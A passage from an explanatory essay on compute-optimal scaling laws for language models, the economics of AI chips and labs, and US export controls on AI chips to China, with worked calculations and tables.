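The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The same fault had made the published error range so narrow that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with a more precise method and again found an exponent of about 0.50, with an error range more than forty times as wide as the published one. The correction strengthened the case for increasing model size and training data together.

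Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on almost five times as many tokens. The middle rows of the table show the corrected formula applied to both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
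| Compute by the 6ND estimate | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total predicted loss, including E | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher's shortage of data raised its loss more than twice as much as its limited size did. By the same formula, a model with a better balance of size and data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute, so researchers later counted the change in balance as algorithmic progress. Chinchilla's loss was only slightly lower than Gopher's, but it scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects on MMLU, a test of exam questions. Its average score in March 2022 exceeded what a group of forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023.

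The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better method of adjusting its parameters during training, which had helped in tests on smaller models. Cost limited DeepMind to this one pair of large runs. Still, the result agreed with hundreds of smaller runs, and Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing on most tests.

Researchers took longer to work out why Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Developers usually shrink it during a run, and the model improves as the adjustments become small. Kaplan and colleagues generally planned their runs for about 130 billion tokens and measured the loss at earlier points, when the learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues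 argued that this made short runs look worse than they could have been, which contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than data. Many of the older models were also very small, and the trend bends at larger sizes. In 2024, however, Porian and colleagues reproduced the older law and traced the gap to other causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer out of their compute count. Their warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, was too long for small models, and they hadn't tuned settings such as the batch size to each model size. Once Porian and colleagues corrected these points, their results agreed with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, even without carefully shrinking the learning rate.

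Zou and colleagues argue that the two laws are compatible because each is the solution to the same problem under a different bottleneck. However, the laws give different model sizes for the same compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of each size with 10^21 FLOP, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model based on their own law beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model based on the older one.

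### Why developers train on more data than the rule suggests

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the 20-to-1 ratio as optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Serving users takes additional compute, about two FLOP per parameter for every token the model processes. A smaller model uses less compute per token for as long as it is in use, and extra training data can make up for the lost parameters.

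Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with a model half as large, with 35 billion parameters. Under the corrected formula, the loss from limited size rises from 0.081 to 0.104, so the loss from limited data has to fall from 0.075 to 0.053. This takes 2.6 times as many training tokens, about 3.6 trillion, or 104 per parameter. Training then takes 30 percent more compute, but serving each token takes half as much. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. With 100 million users each using 1,000 tokens a day, that takes less than a month.

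The data and compute needed to match Chinchilla's loss rise quickly as the model shrinks. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need 21 times its data and about five times its training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough. These figures are rough because they extend the formula well beyond the data-to-parameter ratios at which DeepMind fitted it.

Developers have nevertheless trained small models on very large amounts of text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A small model can also run on cheaper hardware, which matters to a company that lets others download its models. The more tokens a developer serves, the more it saves by training a smaller model for longer, so a successful product increases its demand for text.

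### What the laws are still good for

Developers cannot train a frontier model several times to find the best settings, so they still fit scaling laws to small runs and extrapolate. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) describes the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as dominant. The Delphi project (2026) reports laws that extrapolate 300-fold past the runs used to fit them.

The form of the scaling law has held up better than its constants. Bi and colleagues found in 2024 that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter, so the ratio of 20 is not universal. Fitting the law is also delicate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models explain the same data about equally well, to scaling laws. It cites another 2026 study that found systematic biases in the method of fitting a curve to each valley. A lab can therefore borrow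 the approach, but it has to measure the constants using its own data and training methods.

The laws also predict only the loss on text, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that chip memory is often a tighter limit than chip speed in fine-tuning, a form of post-training in which a developer adapts a finished model to a particular use.

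The assumption that has aged worst is that fresh text is free and unlimited. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula treats every token as new, so it can't describe a developer who trains on the same text several times. Bryant and Liu separate the number of distinct examples, D, from the total number seen, T, and write

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last term in h covers overfitting, the tendency of a large model to memorise a small dataset. Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine sets of training runs, mostly small ones. They used each formula to predict the results of the runs with the most compute or the most data from the other runs. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests.

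Their version also lets a developer account for the price of data. If data is free, the best plan is the one Hoffmann and colleagues found. As data becomes more expensive relative to compute, the developer should buy less of it and train on it for more passes.

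## 2020 to 2026: the cost of compute and competition between firms

Scaling laws let a company estimate how much a larger training run would improve its model. They also suggested that companies with smaller budgets would fall behind. Because the largest runs kept getting more expensive, economists writing in 2023 expected the market for the best models to end up with one or very few producers. More companies kept up than these economists expected. By 2026, companies that supplied compute seemed to be gaining more from its scarcity than companies that trained models.

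### Fixed costs and the number of firms

A company pays for a training run once, however many customers use the model, and then pays only to run copies of it. If two companies train equally good models, they pay for the training twice. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that these costs push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two.

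GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, and Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek thought sums of this size would not keep rivals out for long. They saw the cost of building still larger models as the real barrier, and they expected intense competition among weaker models that more companies could afford. They also suggested that governments might have to regulate the leading developers like public utilities.

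A textbook model shows how a fixed cost limits the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a total of S on AI each year, and n identical firms each decide how much to sell and let the market set the price. In equilibrium, a fraction 1/n of the price is left after running costs. Each firm has revenue of S/n, so it earns S/n² before paying for training. If training costs F a year, firms can recover it only if

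S/n² ≥ F, or n ≤ √(S/F)

If spending (S) is $100 billion and training costs (F) are $4 billion, the market can support five firms. If training costs then rise 3.5 times while spending only doubles, it can support three. The number would stay at five if spending grew as fast as training costs. If the firms instead undercut each other's prices (Bertrand competition) and their models are interchangeable, two firms are enough to drive the price down to running cost, and neither recovers its training costs.

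When Vipra and Korinek wrote their paper, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described a very different market 14 months later. Sixteen labs had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users pick the better of two models' answers. OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs, which is close to Bertrand competition. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so anyone willing to spend enough could apparently still enter.

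Some of these companies didn't need to recover their costs by selling access to models. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, gave its Llama models away. The textbook formula can therefore underestimate how many firms will train large models. Revenue was much more concentrated among firms than model quality was. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI.

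Korinek and Vipra still thought the market could tip towards one or a few firms. Many markets for digital platforms had begun with a crowd of firms that lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors could charge more. Signs of similar consolidation appeared in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. But a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, unlike a user of a social network. A lab might still pull away from its rivals if its models helped it develop the next generation faster. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether training costs or expected profits would rise faster.

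Their assumption that running costs are low has held up less well. Heavy users of ordinary software cost the provider little more than light users, but according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, using AI ten times more heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about half of it on serving users. If its usage had doubled while research spending stayed the same, its compute cost per unit of use would have fallen by a quarter, compared with half if serving users were free. A large lab still has an advantage over a small one, but a weaker one than the 2023 argument implied.

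### Who owns the chips

Lower-ranked universities began to fall behind in AI research well before ChatGPT. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a surprise that made graphics processors valuable for AI research, and used conferences in other parts of computer science to estimate what would have happened without it. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

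Ahmed and Wahed attributed part of this "compute divide" to unequal access to computing power. They analysed the words in the papers and found that large firms worked more on deep learning, which needs a lot of compute, than universities did. But the firms also had private datasets and paid salaries that few universities could match, so the study can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of data and pay. The top universities did well partly because firms chose them as research partners.

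Newer estimates measure the chips directly. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in chips Google designed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise found that companies own a growing share of the largest systems, compared with universities and governments, but noted that researchers without their own machines can still rent them.

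Most leading AI developers rent too. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five of them used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
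| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation, so the five labs' share was a little under 40 percent. Smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media used some of the rest.

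Concentrated ownership of chips has not yet produced an equally concentrated market for models, because the owners rent chips to competing labs. Google rents them to Anthropic even though their models compete. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to cripple OpenAI. OpenAI has since reduced this danger by signing deals with Google and Amazon.

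The largest cloud and internet companies are spending heavily on chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending rose from $141 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It projects $770 billion for all of 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

### Where scarcity earns a profit

Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, other companies supply the memory, and cloud companies install the finished machines and rent them out. A company in this chain can charge well above its costs if its customers have few alternatives and nobody can expand supply quickly.

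Nvidia's dominance of chip design is vulnerable because its largest customers can afford to design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that five customers accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Google already avoids paying much of Nvidia's profit margin by using its own chips, and Amazon's chips supply much of Anthropic's compute. Researchers have been slower to switch. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of the chips cited in published AI work, puts Nvidia's share at about 91 percent.

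TSMC is less exposed to this kind of competition because it makes chips for Nvidia and several of Nvidia's rivals. It can't expand quickly because the machines for a major factory upgrade take 12 to 18 months to arrive and a new factory takes years to build.

Memory is an example of how profit can shift within the chain. Suppose each AI chip needs one processor and one set of memory, and factories can make 10 million processors but only 8 million sets of memory. Two million processors are useless until more memory arrives, so buyers will bid up the price of memory rather than processors. The supply of high-bandwidth memory was one of the limits on chip production in 2025, so its makers could charge more for what they already produced.

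Cloud companies also gain when compute is short. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026. In the same period, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic one whole data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI had spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. A lab that had built more capacity than it needed for its own models could earn money from a more successful competitor. But cloud companies have to buy new chips at high prices and hope rents stay high long enough to pay for them. Capital spending already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, so it's too early to say how much of the gain they will keep.

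Model developers have to pay these prices while competition limits what they can charge. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the risk they take in buying capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Too much capacity reduces their profits, and too little causes outages and usage limits that drive customers away.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term supply. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges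 and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit, but its margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.

To avoid short-term prices, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. Long contracts make compute cheaper, but they also make the cost of serving customers closer to a fixed cost, which Anthropic must pay even if customers leave.

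Those customers can also turn to other leading labs or to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A developer can raise its prices only by as much as its lead over these alternatives is worth to customers, however much it paid for the training run.

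### Do better algorithms reduce the demand for chips?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on a base model trained with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would buy fewer chips, but Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would probably increase spending on compute.

Its argument depends on how buyers respond when AI becomes cheaper. Let w be the share of all spending that goes to AI, p the price of AI relative to other goods, and σ the elasticity of substitution between AI and those goods. In a standard model of demand with a constant σ,

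w/(1 − w) = k · p^(1−σ)

where k is a constant. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of spending and a better algorithm cuts its price to a third. If σ is 2, the share rises to 2.9 percent. If σ is 0.5, it falls to 0.6 percent, and if σ is 1, it stays the same. If compute is the main cost of AI and the price of chips doesn't change, spending on chips moves in the same direction. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore requires σ to be above 1.

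The history of computers offers evidence on both sides. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing to about 1 percent of US output by 2000, but has since fallen to about 0.6 percent even though computers continued to improve. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, since people have little use for a second mobile phone. It expects the AI market to avoid saturation if AI can replace workers across the economy, because about 60 percent of US output goes to labour. But it accepts that greater efficiency would reduce spending if AI remains mostly a better chatbot.

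Better algorithms also improve the results of the largest training runs, which gives the leading labs a reason to spend more on those runs. The same algorithms let poorer companies match last year's models. Epoch AI calls these the performance effect and the access effect. Not every technique has both. Distillation, for example, mostly helps a developer copy what a stronger model can already do, so it gives the leading labs little reason to buy more chips.

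Investment in chips has risen sharply while algorithms improved. This refutes the claim that efficiency always lowers spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. ChatGPT's success might have led companies to buy as many chips even if algorithms hadn't improved. Nobody has yet measured σ for AI.

### Construction times

Even a company that can pay for more compute has to wait for it. Using figures for mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that the wait would lengthen as projects grew, slowing the growth of compute.

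| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre with a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

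The wait to see what an investment in compute earns grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI assumed that investors would not risk a thousandfold expansion all at once, but would fund a smaller step and see what the resulting products earned before deciding on the next. Each larger step therefore delays the next decision. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

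Companies can sometimes build data centres faster than usual. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Epoch AI took this possibility into account but still expected some slowdown.

Investors have financed compute without waiting for AI companies' revenue to grow. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders had arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected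 part, which would be repaid last after a default.

Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to limit the leading labs soon. But executives from three smaller cloud companies said on a panel, reported by The Information, that capital has become a tighter limit than compute, since a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Both may be right about different companies, because a lab with rapidly growing revenue and a rich supplier's backing can borrow on terms that a newcomer can't get.

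OpenAI's spending has also grown faster than the 2.2-fold trend. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. But the leading labs have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and they can't do that indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. After five years they use about 80 percent of the total.

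From then on, the labs' compute could grow little faster than chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion, or around 7 percent of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, the labs' compute would keep growing, but more slowly, as factories added new and better chips each year.

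## 2022 to 2026: chips and the power of states

The chip shortage enriched suppliers and gave governments a way to influence who could train the best models. In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Four years later China had perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, some of it on smuggled chips, yet its best models were only months behind the world's best.

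### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why compute suits regulation. A government can detect chips, deny them to particular users, count them, and reach most of the supply through a few companies.

A large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Unlike a copied dataset, these buildings are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such images to help estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia.

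Regulators can set numerical limits on chips because chips have a rated speed. US rules use total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes a rule that would have let most countries each import chips with a combined score of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Regulators couldn't write a similar quota for data or ideas, because a billion tokens of good text may be worth more than ten billion of bad text, and algorithms can't be measured by quantity.

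Supply is concentrated in chipmaking machinery as well as in chip design and manufacturing. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The US government therefore needs the cooperation of only a few companies and allies.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also warned that controls encourage smuggling and push the excluded country to build its own supply chain, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

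### Four years of export controls

The first US export rules, issued on October 7, 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip above two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Officials would normally refuse to grant one. The rules stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed two chips for China that computed as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly.

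The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security blocked these as well with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which removed the data-exchange threshold. The rule also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which suits running trained models. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers would need to build competing chips.

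The Biden administration imposed the quota on most countries in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the quota was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and never enforced it.

The new administration tightened the controls and then loosened them. It blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again within months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming chip sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, so China could also use its exports as leverage. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

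The largest loosening came in January 2026. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application instead of presuming refusal when companies sought to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to US customers or delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets this as a move from strict exclusion to managed access. The chips also had to pass through the United States and incur a 25 percent tariff, which gave the government part of the profit from their scarcity.

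Few H200s reached mainland China, and by late 2026 the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In July a US official told Congress that exports had been minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that when deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, each company had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

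Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and apparently don't tell the US government either, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). In November 2026 the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted these rentals. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant compute to a company headquartered in China. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also makes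 it harder for unapproved chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

Meanwhile, Congress was preparing to limit the president's freedom to loosen the controls. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3, 2026 to add three bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The third, the Chip Security Act, was originally a proposal to require exported chips to carry a way to verify their location. China had denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

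### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Quartz contrasted this with reports of a $120 million order for 2,400 banned H100s and of arrests in Singapore in a case involving $390 million worth of servers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded in 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the export controls.

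On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

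Huang confirmed in his testimony that smuggling happens, but not its scale. When senators asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them, he didn't give a number. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how the company got its chips. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore entity and three weeks after the US government tightened the rules on Chinese-headquartered companies. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. With Alibaba as its main customer, it then raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips without a licence, because on paper it was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept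 supplying it. McGuire, who favours stricter controls, considers this at least a massive compliance failure.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and much of the evidence comes from indictments and press reports, which cover only discovered cases.

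Trade records provide a partial check on the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 H100s at $50,000 each, the price implied by the $120 million order. That is about a tenth of the median estimate. If the median is right, most of the smuggled chips must have come by other routes. Part of the difference may also be legal shipments that the two countries recorded differently, for example if servers made in Malaysia travelled through a third country.

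### How far China is behind

Estimates of China's compute depend on whether they count chips by location or by owner, and on which chips they miss. The table gives Epoch AI's figures.

| What Epoch AI compared | Chinese side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute sold since 2022 | About 10 percent in China | 72 percent in the United States |
| Ownership of AI compute at the end of 2025 | Just over 5 percent, without smuggled chips | 71 percent held by five companies |
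| Computing power of chips produced in 2026 | Huawei: less than 4 percent of Nvidia's | Nvidia |
| Largest single sites in the comparison | Huawei's Horinger: 81,000 H100 equivalents | SpaceX's Colossus 2: about 14 times as much |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that the share owned by Chinese companies had fallen. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the share to about 8 or 9 percent. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate the compute available to those companies by an unknown amount.

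The gap between models is much smaller. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed models in the first half of 2026. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by the website *US vs China*, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. These comparisons cover only released models, and the March 2026 figure relies on a leaderboard where users vote on answers, which may be a poor measure of performance on long or difficult work.

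A simple calculation shows how surprising the short lag is. If the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and both multiply their compute by g each year, a follower using the same methods reaches the leader's present level after

t = ln R / ln g

years. With R at 7.2, from the first row of the table, and g at 5, the recent growth rate for frontier training runs, the lag is 1.2 years. If better methods available to both also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, g is effectively 15 and the lag falls to about nine months. Chinese developers did better than that. They may have used compute more efficiently, rented it abroad or trained on the outputs of American models. National totals may also exaggerate the gap between individual labs, since American compute is divided among more companies and far more users.

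### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls point to the difficulty Chinese companies have had in replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be

1/11 × 1/9 ≈ 1 percent

of Nvidia's, assuming it gets no foreign memory. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply, it would have 11 times as much memory and still produce only about 11 percent as much as Nvidia. Memory is the bottleneck now, but by 2028 weak chips would matter increasingly too. Controls on memory and chipmaking machinery may therefore do more lasting damage than controls on finished chips.

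Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. In January 2026, leading figures in Chinese AI played down their chances of overtaking the United States because of the compute gap, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). If compute is what holds Chinese labs back, selling China more chips would quickly help them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

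Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. After the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Geopolitechs argues that once Chinese customers and programmers are used to domestic systems, they won't return to Nvidia even if the controls end. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some, while models designed to need little compute are spreading. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

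The chips in Hong Kong complicate both arguments. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them have almost as much computing power as the chips smugglers had brought into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. China is turning them away, so its government evidently values independence from American suppliers more than a quick increase in compute. This supports the critics' claim that the controls strengthened China's resolve to build its own chips, but it also means part of China's present shortage is its own choice.

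Money is another reason for the gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably own fewer chips even without export controls. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company that can't get chips also can't serve paying customers.

Prices would be the best evidence that the controls limit China's access to chips. If they do, buyers in China should pay well above the world price for the same chip, and the premium should fall when rules loosen. A period in which both governments allowed free trade in H200s would also show whether Chinese models improved faster as a result. Critics of the controls need to show that Chinese chip production has risen faster than it would have with only the subsidies China had been paying since well before 2022. Comparing Chinese labs with plenty of chips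 to those with few could test whether scarcity produced efficient methods. If the labs with few chips aren't unusually efficient, the controls probably contributed little to those methods.

The two effects can also occur at different times. Controls can slow Chinese labs for several years while giving Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to improve. Whether the United States gains overall then depends on how much a temporary lead is worth.

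### Hosting chips and controlling them

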